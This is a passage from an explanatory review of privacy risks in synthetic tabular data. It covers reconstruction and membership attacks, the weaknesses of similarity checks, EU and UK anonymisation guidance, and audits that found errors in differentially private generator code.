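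Golob and colleagues give more credit for correctly guessing rarer values. If count(v) of the n source records have the value v, a correct guess of v earns n/count(v) points, and the score is the percentage of all possible points that the attacker earns. In the clinic's source table, diabetes, asthma and heart failure have three patients each and Huntington's has one. A correct guess earns about 3.3 points for a common diagnosis and 10 for Huntington's, so each diagnosis accounts for 10 of the 40 possible points. An attacker who answers "diabetes" for everyone scores 25%, and so does one who gets only patient 8, who has Huntington's, right. Plain accuracy would give them 30% and 10%.

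The table shows the scores of their strongest attack on 10,000 US census records, averaged over all hidden columns.

| Release method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | real rows, rare ones deleted | 53.1 |
| TabDDPM | diffusion model | 40.4 |
| Synthpop | statistical models, column by column | 30.7 |
| TVAE | neural network | 27.6 |
| Rank swapping | real rows, some values exchanged | 26.7 |
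| MST, ε = 1,000 | noisy counts | 26.1 |
| MST, ε = 10 | noisy counts | 25.7 |
| CTGAN | neural network | 24.9 |
| ARF | random forests | 23.8 |
| MST, ε = 1 | noisy counts | 23.5 |
| AIM, ε = 1 | noisy counts | 22.4 |
| MST, ε = 0.1 | noisy counts | 16.1 |
| No attack: always guess the commonest value | | about 10.5 |

A score of 40.4 is an average over columns, some much easier to attack than others, so it doesn't mean that the attacker recovered 40% of people's data. Against TabDDPM, a random forest (a standard predictor that combines many decision trees) scored 77.9 on whether someone had a high income, the column a real attacker would care about, but only 0.9 on a technical column with 8,477 different values.

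The choice of release method affected the scores far more than the choice of attack. The random forest scored from 16.0 to 52.3 depending on the release method. The strongest attack, the team's own, starts from random forests and then adjusts the guesses for different columns so that they fit together. On average it beat the plain random forest by less than two points. Annamalai and colleagues' method had beaten earlier attacks on RAP by 5 to 10 points, but here it did no better than a random forest on yes-or-no columns and was too slow for columns with many values. A data holder therefore can't assume that such an attack requires an expert.

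The results also depended on how many columns the attacker knew and which ones. On the census data, raising the number of known columns from three to six added 15.5 points to the random forest's score, while going from six to ten added only 2.7. Six columns that included employment and working hours helped more than six demographic ones (27.8 against 24.2). On the diabetes survey, demographic details were more useful.

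### Privacy budgets above ten

Golob and colleagues ran six differentially private generators at privacy budgets from ε = 0.1 to ε = 1,000. On the census data, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 increased the attacker's average score across three attacks by 5.7 to 11.4 points, depending on the generator. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the average by −0.9 to +3.4 points, and for three of the six generators the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

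This is probably because these generators can only reproduce the statistics they were built to measure. Once the noise on MST's tables of counts is small, for instance, a larger privacy budget makes those tables only slightly more exact and adds no information about relationships that MST didn't measure.

This levelling-off means that a generator with a very large ε may resist reconstruction much better than its nearly empty guarantee suggests. It also means that a data holder who chooses ε = 10 gets little more protection from reconstruction than one who chooses 1,000. The levelling-off isn't a guarantee, and it doesn't extend to membership inference. Earlier work by the same group found that membership attacks on two of these generators kept improving all the way to ε = 1,000. Small traces of a record can be enough to answer the yes-or-no question of membership but too little for reconstruction,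 which needs several columns to be right. The team didn't test neural generators trained with DP-SGD or differentially private language models, and the pattern may not hold for them.

### Memorisation or ordinary statistics

A sceptic can object that most of these "leaks" are ordinary statistics, which apply equally to people who were never in the data. Stadler and colleagues saw this when they tried to infer race in the hospital data. For one target they examined closely, the attacker did about as well when the target's record was left out of the source data as when it was included.

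Golob and colleagues tested the objection by comparing the attack's success on people in the source data with its success on others from the same population, so the difference measures memorisation. They used 1,000 census records and hid only whether each person had a high income, so guessing scores 50.

| Release method | People in the source | People outside it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | +20.0 |
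| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | +13.5 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 | +13.1 |
| ARF | 65.9 | 63.6 | +2.3 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | +1.6 |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 59.9 | 58.9 | +1.0 |
| AIM, ε = 1 | 57.0 | 56.6 | +0.4 |
| TVAE | 63.3 | 63.4 | −0.1 |

The objection holds for most synthetic data, but not for TabDDPM. Only the three largest differences were statistically significant, and two of those came from methods that release real rows. Synthpop gives an attacker a great deal of information, but nearly all of it applies equally to people outside the source. TabDDPM revealed as much about outsiders as Synthpop did, but its difference was eight times as large, even though all its rows are artificial.

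A difference near zero is an average, so a few people could still be badly exposed. The guesses can also still be harmful, as Dwork's example of Mary the smoker shows. The test measures whether leaving a person out would have protected them. For a Synthpop release, leaving someone out mostly wouldn't have, so a data holder who worries about the inference has to publish less accurate statistics or none.

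### Who is exposed

Before running any attack, Golob and colleagues picked out the 10% of people whose public details were most unusual. TabDDPM exposed these people 3.4 times as much as everyone else, and the ratio was between 2.6 and 2.9 with other attacks. TabDDPM also exposed American Indian and Alaska Native people, who made up 1.1% of the data, seven times as much as white people. The likely explanation, as with patient 8, is that a rare combination of details tends to point to a single real person. A table of 10,000 would include only about 110 American Indian and Alaska Native people, so the sevenfold figure is less reliable than the finding that they were more exposed.

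Cell suppression deleted many records from the smallest groups, so American Indian and Alaska Native people scored 4.1, compared with 29.8 for white people. But Black people scored 61.0. Under MST, every group's score stayed within one and a half times the average, even at ε = 1,000. Two releases with similar average scores can therefore put very different groups at risk.

Golob and colleagues also measured how often membership inference and reconstruction disagree about who is exposed. They ranked the 10,000 people whose records trained TabDDPM by their exposure to each attack. Of these people, 3,269 were in the more exposed half of one ranking and the less exposed half of the other. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 5,000 people, so the attacks partly agree about who is exposed.

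The membership attack in this comparison looks for the synthetic row closest to a person's record, because a near-copy reveals that the person was in the data. The people flagged only by this attack mostly had typical public details but rare hidden values, and the release contained a near-copy of their record. The people flagged only by reconstruction had unusual public details, common hidden values and no near-copy, and were more often women and members of racial minorities. Reconstruction can work without a near-copy because a predictor can learn about an unusual person from rows that don't closely match them.

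### Diffusion generators

Diffusion models produce some of the most realistic synthetic tables, so their tendency to memorise matters. During training, a neural network learns to predict random noise that has been added to real rows. To make a new row, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

Membership attacks on diffusion models work because the network tends to predict noise better on rows it trained on. An attacker with the model's weights takes a candidate row, adds noise at several strengths, and records how far off the network's predictions are. The attacker does the same with shadow models, which are practice generators whose training rows the attacker knows, and trains a classifier to recognise the errors typical of training rows. An attacker without the weights can train a new diffusion model on the synthetic rows and measure its errors instead.

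*MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, organised in 2025 to test such attacks. Each generator was trained on 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. Contestants received 30 practice generators with known training rows. They then had to judge, for each of 20 new generators, which of 200 transactions had been in its training data. Half of them had. The score was the share of training transactions they identified while wrongly flagging at most 10% of the others, so guessing would score 10%.

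Over three months, 71 participants made more than 700 submissions. On a single table, the winning team identified 46% of members with the generator's weights and 25% with only the synthetic rows. When the generator covered several linked tables, the figures were 35% and 23%. Differential privacy with ε = 1 would have limited any attacker to 27%. The runners-up used very different methods and reached 39% with the weights and 22% without them on a single table, so the leakage doesn't depend on one method of attack.

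The contest scored each team on its better result against two single-table generators, TabDDPM and TabSyn. Most teams attacked TabDDPM, and the few that tried both did better against it than against TabSyn, which compresses each row into a short code and applies diffusion to the codes. *FERMI* (2026) also found TabDDPM easier to attack than TabSyn when it ran one kind of attack on three datasets. TabDiff, a third diffusion generator, leaked heavily on housing data but hardly at all on grocery orders. Compression may blur the details of individual records, but attackers have also spent less effort on models that use it, so a TabSyn release that survives today's attacks may still be vulnerable to better ones.

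Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues (2026), in *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models*, tested which choices by the data holder increase leakage. They varied one setting at a time on the Czech bank data and on records of diabetic patients from 130 US hospitals, using TabDiff and ClavaDDPM, an improved version of TabDDPM. Attacks succeeded much less often when the generator had more training rows, and more often with longer training, larger models and more synthetic rows. On the bank data, the quality of ClavaDDPM's output largely stopped improving well before the end of the longest training runs, while leakage kept rising.

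A data holder can therefore sometimes improve privacy without giving up much by stopping training earlier or choosing a smaller model. Collecting more real data can also help. Golob and colleagues found that increasing the diabetes survey from 1,000 to 100,000 records cut the random forest's score against TabDDPM from 75.1 to 47.7. The same increase raised the score against cell suppression from 58.6 to 87.1, because fewer combinations of details were rare enough to delete.

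Zamanlooy and colleagues also weakened the attacker. Training one shadow model instead of 20 on the bank data, or instead of seven on the hospital data, lowered the share of members identified by less than three percentage points. In a companion white paper, the Vector Institute's *Privacy Potions for Production* (2026), the attacker's practice data came from different customers, from a later period, or from tables with half the columns replaced by random values. When the attacker had the weights, its success rate fell from 46% to no lower than 41%, and without them it barely changed. The attack did weaken noticeably when the shadow models had far too little training, and it collapsed on the hospital data when they were too small.

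### What a real attacker would face

All these teams built their own synthetic releases from public datasets, and none attacked a deployed product. They also knew the right answers, whereas a real attacker would have a list of guesses and no way to check them. Golob and colleagues calculated that the score would rise by more than eleven points if an attacker could pick the right one of several attacks for each person. But nothing in the known details indicated which attack to trust, so no one could achieve that gain.

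The MIDST contest was also unrealistic because exactly half the candidates were members. The Czech dataset has about a million transactions, and each generator used 20,000 of them. The winning attack, applied to the whole dataset, would correctly flag about 9,200 members and wrongly flag about 98,000 other transactions, so only about one flag in twelve would be right. A stricter threshold might make a larger share of the flags correct, but the contest ranked teams only on this looser one. The attack would be more dangerous to someone the attacker already had good reason to think was in the data.

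The attackers in these studies also had a lot of help. Stadler and colleagues' attacker knew the generator's algorithm and had 10,000 similar records, Annamalai and colleagues' attacker knew everyone's public details, and the contestants received ready-made practice models. The Vector Institute's experiments suggest that attacks can work with quite poor practice data, at least against diffusion models. Golob and colleagues' attacker needed only the released table and a few facts about the target, but those facts were always correct, whereas real public records contain errors. Their results also show that auditors can overestimate or underestimate the risk if they guess wrongly which columns attackers know.

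Other features of the experiments make the risk look smaller than it is. MIDST tested attacks on single transactions, although the average customer in the Czech dataset has nearly 190. According to Ward and colleagues, the winning team ignored the linked tables even in the tracks that supplied them, so its scores don't reflect what a customer's combined records would reveal. Golob and colleagues attacked only published tables, and they expect that someone with the generator's weights could do better. They also left out tables generated by language models, although a language model fine-tuned on a table is large and learns directly from individual records, the features they hold responsible for TabDDPM's memorisation.

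## Similarity checks and legal claims of anonymity

Attacks like these take expertise and a lot of computing, so many companies and researchers use similarity checks instead. A similarity check measures how close the synthetic rows are to the source records, then does the same for a holdout set, a sample of real records from the same population that the generator never used. The idea is that the synthetic rows should be about as close to the source as the holdout records are, and no closer.

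### Three checks on the clinic's release

The simplest distance between two rows is the number of columns in which they differ. Row A of the clinic's ten-row release differs from patient 1 only in the number of nights, so that distance is 1. It differs from patient 2, the next closest, in sex and nights, so that distance is 2. The three common checks work as follows:

- The identical match share is the proportion of synthetic rows that exactly copy a source row. The data pass if it is no higher than the same proportion for the holdout set.
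- The distance to the closest record is the distance from each synthetic row to its nearest source row. The test usually takes the 5th percentile, so that only 5% of rows are closer than that value. The data pass if it is at least as large as the holdout set's.
- The nearest-neighbour distance ratio divides the distance to the nearest source row by the distance to the second nearest. A low ratio means that a synthetic row is much closer to one person than to anyone else. The 5th percentile must again be at least as large as the holdout set's.

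Row A's ratio is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Row G differs from patients 1, 4 and 6 in two columns each, so its ratio is 1.

Suppose the clinic held back ten other patients, including a woman in her sixties from the North with diabetes who stayed four nights. Like row A, she is at distance 1 from patient 1 and distance 2 from patient 2. With only ten rows, the smallest value stands in for the 5th percentile. If no other held-out patient is closer to a source patient or has a lower ratio, the results are as follows.

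| Check | Synthetic rows | Holdout patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical match share | 0% | 0% | Pass |
| Distance to closest record | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| Nearest-neighbour distance ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 | Pass |

The release passes every check even though row F reveals patient 8's diagnosis. Row F is at distance 1 from patient 8 and distance 2 from patient 2, so it has the same scores as row A, which the generator could have produced without patient 1's data.

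### Who relies on them

In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) reviewed the public claims of twelve companies that sell synthetic data. Nine used at least one of the three checks, and the other three used filters that delete synthetic rows too similar to real ones. Eleven claimed to comply with privacy regulations such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Six offered no differential privacy. Ganev worked for one of the twelve, Hazy.

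Researchers also rely on similarity checks. According to Yao and colleagues, the papers that introduced three diffusion generators, TabDDPM, TabDiff and ClavaDDPM, supported their privacy claims only with the distance to the closest record. Ganev and De Cristofaro note in their 2026 paper that the European Commission has used similarity checks to assess synthetic data made from cancer patients' records.

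### Data that pass and still expose people

Ganev and De Cristofaro built datasets that pass all three checks but obviously violate privacy. One is an exact copy of the holdout set. It passes because its distances to the source are the same as the holdout set's, but releasing it would publish half of the real records.

Another contains slightly altered copies of all the unusual source records, along with many copies of one ordinary point. A small version in their 2026 paper has three near-copies and 70 copies of the point (0, 0). The near-copies are about 4% of the 73 rows, so the 5th percentile falls among the ordinary points and the near-copies don't affect the result.

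Filters that remove synthetic rows resembling source records can weaken privacy. Ganev and De Cristofaro drew 100,000 datasets from the true distribution, without using any source records, and then deleted every row that came too close to a source record. The remaining points had a visible hole around each unusual source record, revealing where it was.

These datasets show that the tests can't rule out serious leaks, but no ordinary generator would produce them, so they aren't evidence of how often leaks happen.

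### Rebuilding records from the check results

Some vendors show customers similarity check results for every dataset they generate, as proof of privacy. Because these results are exact calculations on the source records, an attacker can use them to learn about those records. In Ganev and De Cristofaro's simplest attack, the attacker has a person's record and compares the number of identical matches for a synthetic dataset with and without that record added. If the number goes up, the record was in the source. The attack took under a second and was always right. Three earlier membership attacks on the same record had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.95, depending on the generator, and some took more than 120 hours.

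The reconstruction attack ReconSyn starts without anyone's record. The attacker can draw data from one fitted generator and see the check results for any dataset that passes, including datasets the attacker has edited. To find one row's distance, the attacker can surround that row with many copies of another whose distance is known, then calculate the unknown distance from the overall result.

ReconSyn first generates many synthetic datasets and searches sparse regions for rows at distance zero, which are exact copies of source records. It then takes rows that nearly match and changes them one column at a time, using the distances to tell which values are wrong, until they match a real record.

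Ganev and De Cristofaro tested the attack on five generators without differential privacy. They used a small and a full version of Adult, a US census extract, as well as a larger census dataset and MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with each pixel as a column. The table shows the percentage of unusual source records that the attack recovered. For MNIST, this includes records recovered with one wrong pixel.

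| Generator | Adult, small version | Adult | Larger census table | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes | 100 | 95 | 98 | 99 |
| MST | 100 | 90 | 99 | 97 |
| DPGAN | 96 | 78 | 82 | 97 |
| PATE-GAN | 100 | 81 | 83 | 97 |
| CTGAN | 99 | 80 | 90 | 80 |

Sampling alone was enough for the small table. On the full Adult table, it recovered 5% or less from every generator except PrivBayes, and it recovered no digits. Most of the success in those two cases therefore came from correcting near misses. Each phase took less than a day on one rented server.

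The leak comes from the check results, so it doesn't depend on what the generator memorised. When Ganev and De Cristofaro replaced the generator with random draws from the true distribution of a two-column dataset, the attack still recovered 95% of the unusual records. It also recovered more than 95% of the unusual records in the small Adult table when the generator was trained with differential privacy, even at ε = 0.1. Differential privacy's post-processing guarantee doesn't cover the check results, because every check uses the source records again.

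However, the attack depends on repeated access. With only one dataset and one set of results, it recovered 8% to 17% of the unusual records in the small table, most of its guesses were wrong, and it recovered nothing from the larger tables.

A vendor could add noise to the results of its similarity checks, but then every new dataset would use up some of the privacy budget, and customers could no longer generate unlimited data. If the vendor hid the results, customers would have to take its word for them. Capping the number of requests is difficult because the software often runs on the customer's own machines. Ganev and De Cristofaro reported their findings to the two main companies that used the checks. As far as they know, one stopped offering filters alongside differentially private training, and the other changed its marketing materials.

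### Membership inference on data that pass

A data holder who publishes one dataset and keeps the check results secret is much less exposed to ReconSyn. Yao and colleagues tested whether passing the checks is evidence of privacy in that case. They fitted three generators to each of three public tables, two from censuses and one from a bank's marketing campaign, and attacked the 100 records in each table that looked most vulnerable.

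In seven of the nine combinations of generator and source data, every synthetic dataset passed all three checks. The exceptions came from BayNet, a statistical generator. On the UK census, 12% of its datasets failed at least one check, as did 0.4% on the bank data. In most combinations, the membership attack reached an AUC of 0.6 or more for a large share of the targets, and it exceeded 0.8 for some. On the UK census, the attack did as well against the BayNet datasets that passed the checks as against all BayNet datasets.

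Yao and colleagues also attacked all 1,000 source records in one combination, BayNet on the Adult data, because choosing only the most vulnerable records could have exaggerated the problem. The attack's AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54, even though every dataset had passed the similarity checks. Moving the cut-off from the 5th percentile to any other value up to the 10th made no difference.

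They then trained ten TabDDPM and ten ClavaDDPM models, and all 20 synthetic datasets passed the distance check. For each model, the attack had to distinguish 200 records used in training from 200 that were not. Using only the synthetic data, it identified more than 5% of the training records in most datasets, and more than 10% in some, with no false positives. Using the models' weights, it identified more than 20% in all ten TabDDPM datasets and in over half of the ClavaDDPM ones.

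Some researchers use the average distance as a score to compare generators, assuming that a larger distance means better privacy. Yao and colleagues found no clear relationship between this score and the attack's success. The strongest correlation, 0.47 for TabDDPM, contradicted the assumption because datasets further from the source leaked more, but this may be chance, since there were only ten datasets.

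The most exposed record in the nine combinations belonged to the only person in the Adult data whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That country appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets CTGAN produced after training on this record, and in none of those it produced without it. Country is one of 15 columns, so it barely affects the distance, and the synthetic rows that contained it weren't the closest to the person's real record. Patient 8 had the same problem in the clinic's table. A check for unique values would catch both cases, but it would miss people whose values are unusual only in combination.

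Fantino, Rondina and colleagues (2026) also concluded in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data* that checks based on closeness to the source don't fully measure what an attacker can do.

### What the checks are good for

Similarity checks are easy to run and take little computation. They need only the data, whereas Yao and colleagues needed 2,000 generators to measure the risk to one record. They don't make the data less accurate, and nobody has to choose a privacy budget or know how to attack a generator. They detect an important kind of failure, in which a generator produces lightly altered source records or a careless supplier presents such records as synthetic. Comparing the results with a holdout set is sensible because many unrelated people will match by chance in a table with few columns.

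A data holder can run similarity checks before trying real attacks, and keep the results private. A failure is a good reason to investigate, although the results can change between datasets drawn from the same generator, or when the data holder splits the real records differently between source and holdout. A pass shows that the data aren't mostly copies, but not that any particular person is safe.

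### The legal test of anonymity

The GDPR covers personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person, and does not apply to anonymous data. A company that can show its synthetic data are anonymous may therefore share and reuse them without the law's restrictions. Producing the data still counts as processing personal data and needs a legal basis.

In a 2014 opinion, a working party of EU data protection authorities set out three risks that anonymisation must deal with: singling out a person, linking records about them, and inferring information about them. In their 2026 paper, Ganev and De Cristofaro match each risk to an attack that a data holder can run.

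| Legal risk | Attack | What the attack leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Compare the generator's behaviour, or the check results, with and without one person's record | Someone whose rare combination of values appears in the release |
| Linking | Membership inference, which links a record to the source data | Matching synthetic rows with other databases |
| Inference | Attribute inference | Anything the attacker could have learned without the person's record |

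Reconstruction is relevant to all three because it reveals the whole record. Membership inference fits least well, because linking ordinarily means combining datasets. Ganev and De Cristofaro describe their list as incomplete. A successful attack is evidence that a risk remains, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the data is anonymous.

Some researchers conclude that synthetic data alone don't meet the legal standard for anonymity, even with similarity checks. They think differential privacy can meet it if the data holder applies it properly and chooses a suitable privacy budget, ε. But regulators haven't agreed on a value of ε or an attack success rate that would make data anonymous.

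Ganev and De Cristofaro also argue that assessors should judge the generator as well as the dataset. The generator learned from personal data, nobody knows in advance how much it memorised, and many products let customers keep generating new data from it. One release from the clinic's generator might by chance reveal nothing about patient 8, and the next might expose his diagnosis. The argument is weaker when the data holder publishes one dataset and deletes the generator.

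### What regulators say now

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted a draft replacement for the 2014 opinion. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set out three revised criteria:

- No Record Isolation: the data contain no combination of values that is unique to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can connect a record to other data about the same person.
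- No Inference: nobody can use the data to learn something about an identifiable person that could affect them and that general knowledge of the population wouldn't reveal.

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. The EDPB discusses synthetic data and AI models together under the No Inference criterion because both can represent correlations in the original data without containing the data themselves. Synthetic data fail this criterion if someone can query them with a few details about a person and get new information that depends on that person's record.

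The EDPB suggests testing whether an inference depends on someone's record by producing the data with and without that record and checking whether the inference still works. Like differential privacy, this test allows inferences from general patterns, so a bank's old loan records don't fail the test just because they help predict which new applicants will default.

The EDPB also says that a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, and that an attack can succeed by identifying just one person. A check based on the 5th percentile can't show that the risk is insignificant for everyone. But if an attacker guesses everyone's salary, gets one right and can't tell which, the EDPB doesn't count the attack as effective. Many attacks on synthetic tables produce guesses of this kind, whereas ReconSyn uses the check results to confirm each match.

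The cost of attacks is unlikely to support a claim that synthetic data is anonymous. The EDPB considers most known attacks affordable on ordinary hardware and expects AI agents to make them cheaper, though attackers may still struggle to find the extra information they need.

The wording of the EDPB's draft guidelines may still change, since the public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Data holders who judged a dataset anonymous under the 2014 opinion don't have to repeat the assessment.

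The EDPB nevertheless encourages the use of synthetic data. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft and adopted the same day, advise AI developers to consider synthetic data before they collect personal data from the web.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office requires the risk of identification to be "sufficiently remote", as Ganev and De Cristofaro report. It tests this by asking whether a competent, motivated intruder could identify someone, and it applies the same standard to every anonymisation technique. For synthetic data, it suggests using differential privacy to protect people with unusual records. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, has said that distance-based checks alone don't address all privacy concerns and that membership inference attacks can help find the gaps. The European Commission's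 Joint Research Centre once said that synthesis makes attacks "virtually impossible", but the results on outliers contradict this.

The EU's Court of Justice changed the meaning of personal data in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset can now be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. The clinic's table might be anonymous for a research institute that knows none of the patients and keeps the table secure, but it would not be anonymous for the neighbour who knows that patient 8 attends the clinic. If the clinic publishes the table, the neighbour can read it, and the EDPB lists neighbours among the people a data holder may have to consider.

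The GDPR's definition of personal data hasn't changed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes it as an effort to cut businesses' compliance costs. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The member states still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

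## When differentially private synthetic data still leaks

Regulators and researchers tend to recommend differential privacy where similarity checks fall short. Its guarantee applies only to the procedure described in the proof, and a data holder's software may not follow that procedure. Auditors can expose the difference by attacking the software and checking whether the attack succeeds more often than the claimed privacy budget allows.

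### From an attack to a minimum ε

Rearranging differential privacy's limit on membership inference gives the smallest ε that is consistent with what an attack achieved:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose a vendor claims ε = 1 with a δ of one in 100,000, and an auditor's attack correctly flags 30% of members and wrongly flags 1% of outsiders. The ratio of these rates is about 30. The true ε is at least the natural logarithm of that ratio, 3.4, so the vendor's claim is false. Auditors also run the calculation with members and outsiders swapped and keep the larger result.

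Auditors estimate these rates from a limited number of runs with and without the target record, so the estimates vary by chance. If an attack happens to flag one member and no outsiders, its measured false-positive rate is zero and the formula gives an infinite ε. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Debugging Differential Privacy* that auditors avoid this by using confidence intervals, putting the lowest plausible true-positive rate and the highest plausible false-positive rate into the formula. If the 30% and 1% came from 1,000 runs with the record and 1,000 without, the minimum ε falls from 3.4 to about 2.7 at 95% confidence. With 100 runs of each kind, it is about 1.4, still just enough to reject the vendor's claim.

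Tramèr and colleagues used this method on a published training algorithm with a claimed ε of 0.21 for a model that recognises handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 models with one mislabelled image added to the data and 100,000 without it. Their attack correctly flagged 4.922% of the first group and wrongly flagged 0.174% of the second, so ε was almost certainly above 2.79. The code had accounted for the batch size twice, which made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size.

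### Which generators broke their claims

Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, audited six implementations of PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN, three algorithms that had done well in a 2018 NIST contest. PrivBayes and MST work from noisy counts, and DPWGAN is a neural network. The researchers fitted 10,000 generators for each experiment and found that five of the six implementations violated their claimed privacy guarantees.

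| Implementation | Error |
|---|---|
| PrivBayes, DataSynthesizer | Read ranges and categories from the private data; probably other unprotected preparation of the data |
| PrivBayes, Hazy | Read ranges and categories from the private data |
| MST, contest entry | None found |
| MST, SmartNoise | Read ranges and categories from the private data |
| DPWGAN, contest entry | Used the exact number of records to decide when to stop training |
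| DPWGAN, Synthcity | Read ranges and categories from the private data; reused a random seed, so the noise was the same every time |

The result depended heavily on the attack. On ordinary datasets, an attack that counts matching rows exposed violations in 16 of 24 experiments, while one based on the distance to the closest record exposed them in seven. In the nine experiments where only the counting attack found violations, its AUC was at least 0.95 and the distance attack's was close to 0.5.

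After the auditors chose data that removed the range error, even the better attack measured an ε of 0 for SmartNoise's MST, run at a claimed ε of 4. The measured ε rose to 3.10 when they also gave the attacker the generator's parameters, so an audit result of zero may only mean that the attack was weak.

PATE-GAN, a neural generator, protects records by dividing them among several "teacher" models. The teachers vote on whether an artificial row looks real, and the generator learns only from the votes after noise is added. Each person's record should reach only one teacher and so affect only one vote. In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) audited six public implementations, three of them by some of the method's inventors, at a claimed ε of 1. All six leaked more than that ε allows, even on an ordinary medical dataset with a real record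 as the target.

Ganev and colleagues found 19 privacy violations in the code. Two implementations used a single model that saw every record instead of separate teachers. In two others, the teachers shared records, so one person's data could affect every vote. None of the implementations matched the accuracy that the inventors had published. The original code came close only when it was given the exact proportions of the labels in the private data, which leaks information about that data.

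The leak in SmartNoise's version is harder to explain. Its only identified error made it overestimate the privacy budget it had spent, which should have made it safer. Ganev and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how PATE-GAN and its privacy analysis differ from the older method it builds on. If so, even a correct implementation of the published algorithm could leak too much.

Hazy's library now warns users when it reads ranges from their data, but none of the PATE-GAN errors had been fixed by February 2025, eight months after the auditors reported them.

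### Audits in 2026

Two audits in 2026 had more reassuring results for generators that work from noisy counts. Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026), in *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, tested both methods in the open-source library dpmm. They measured leakage with μ, which treats the attacker's task as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. At μ = 0 the curves coincide and the attacker can only guess. The theory allowed a μ of up to 0.45, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.62, and the best attack reached a μ of 0.43.

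That test used a simplified setting with ten identical records, a large δ of 0.01 and no private choice of which tables to measure. Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) then audited a new version of AIM that included that choice, in *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*. Their attack reached 0.50 against a limit of 0.53. The guarantee held in both audits, and the attacks came close enough to the limit that a sizeable error in the tested code would probably have shown up.

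Audits like these require a lot of computation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) counts an audit as efficient only if it runs the software no more than a few times, typically once or twice. Fitting 10,000 copies of the MST contest entry took Annamalai and colleagues more than 14 hours on a 32-core server.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient way to look for faults, which requires access to the code. The tool runs a program on a dataset and records the output of every noisy step. It then runs the program on a dataset that differs by one record and replays the same noisy outputs. If a later calculation that should depend only on those outputs still changes, private data has bypassed the noise. The tool also checks whether one record can change the input to a noisy step by more than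 the programmer declared. The researchers found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. Unlike an attack on the final output, the tool can show a developer where the fault is.

### Ranges and categories

Reading ranges and categories from the private data was the most common error in the table above. Suppose the clinic switches to a noisy-count generator with ε = 1. The program needs a list of possible diagnoses and a range for the nights in hospital before it can count, and the easiest way to get both is from the source table. Without patient 8, the list would not contain Huntington's disease and the longest stay would be seven nights instead of nine. The program adds noise only to the counts, not to the list or range, so any synthetic patient with Huntington's disease would prove that the source table contained a real one.

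Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, measured the effect of taking column ranges from the data, using a table of 4,898 wines. The target record had the highest values in two columns, 289 and 440, where the next highest were 146.5 and 366.5. When PrivBayes and MST took the ranges from the data, the attack was nearly perfect, even with ε = 1 for preparing the data and ε = 1 for the generator. When the ranges came from outside the data, or from a differentially private estimate, the attack did no better than guessing in all but one set-up. It still failed when both ε values were 100.

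Stadler and colleagues had used the same attack against unusual hospital patients, so some of its earlier success against private generators may have come from the ranges rather than the generators. However, the experiment covers only one attack and two generators, and an ε of 100 gives no meaningful guarantee against a better attack.

To estimate a range privately, a program can count the values in increasingly wide bands, add noise to the counts, and use the outermost bands whose noisy counts pass a threshold. One extreme value will rarely be enough to pass. The program can also keep only the categories with high enough noisy counts, which would preserve a diagnosis shared by hundreds of patients but almost always remove patient 8's. According to *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025), private range estimates reduce the usefulness of the synthetic data by 2.5% to 8% on average. Using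 a published codebook, such as a standard list of diagnoses, avoids this loss.

### Errors in the budget

A program can also add noise in the right places but miscalculate how much it needs. For an old version of DataSynthesizer's PrivBayes, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 2.03 when the stated value was 1 and 3.92 when it was 2, so the true ε was about twice the stated one. At a stated ε of 10, their audit missed the error because the number of runs limits the largest ε that an audit can prove. In the PATE-GAN study, even a perfect attack could have proved only about 4.7.

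The contest's expert reviewers missed a subtler error in the DPWGAN entry. Training stopped when the privacy budget ran out, and at low budgets the program calculated the stopping point from the exact number of records. Adding one person could therefore change how long the model trained. With a batch size of one record, the auditors measured an ε of 35.8, against a claimed 0.1.

### Units smaller than a person

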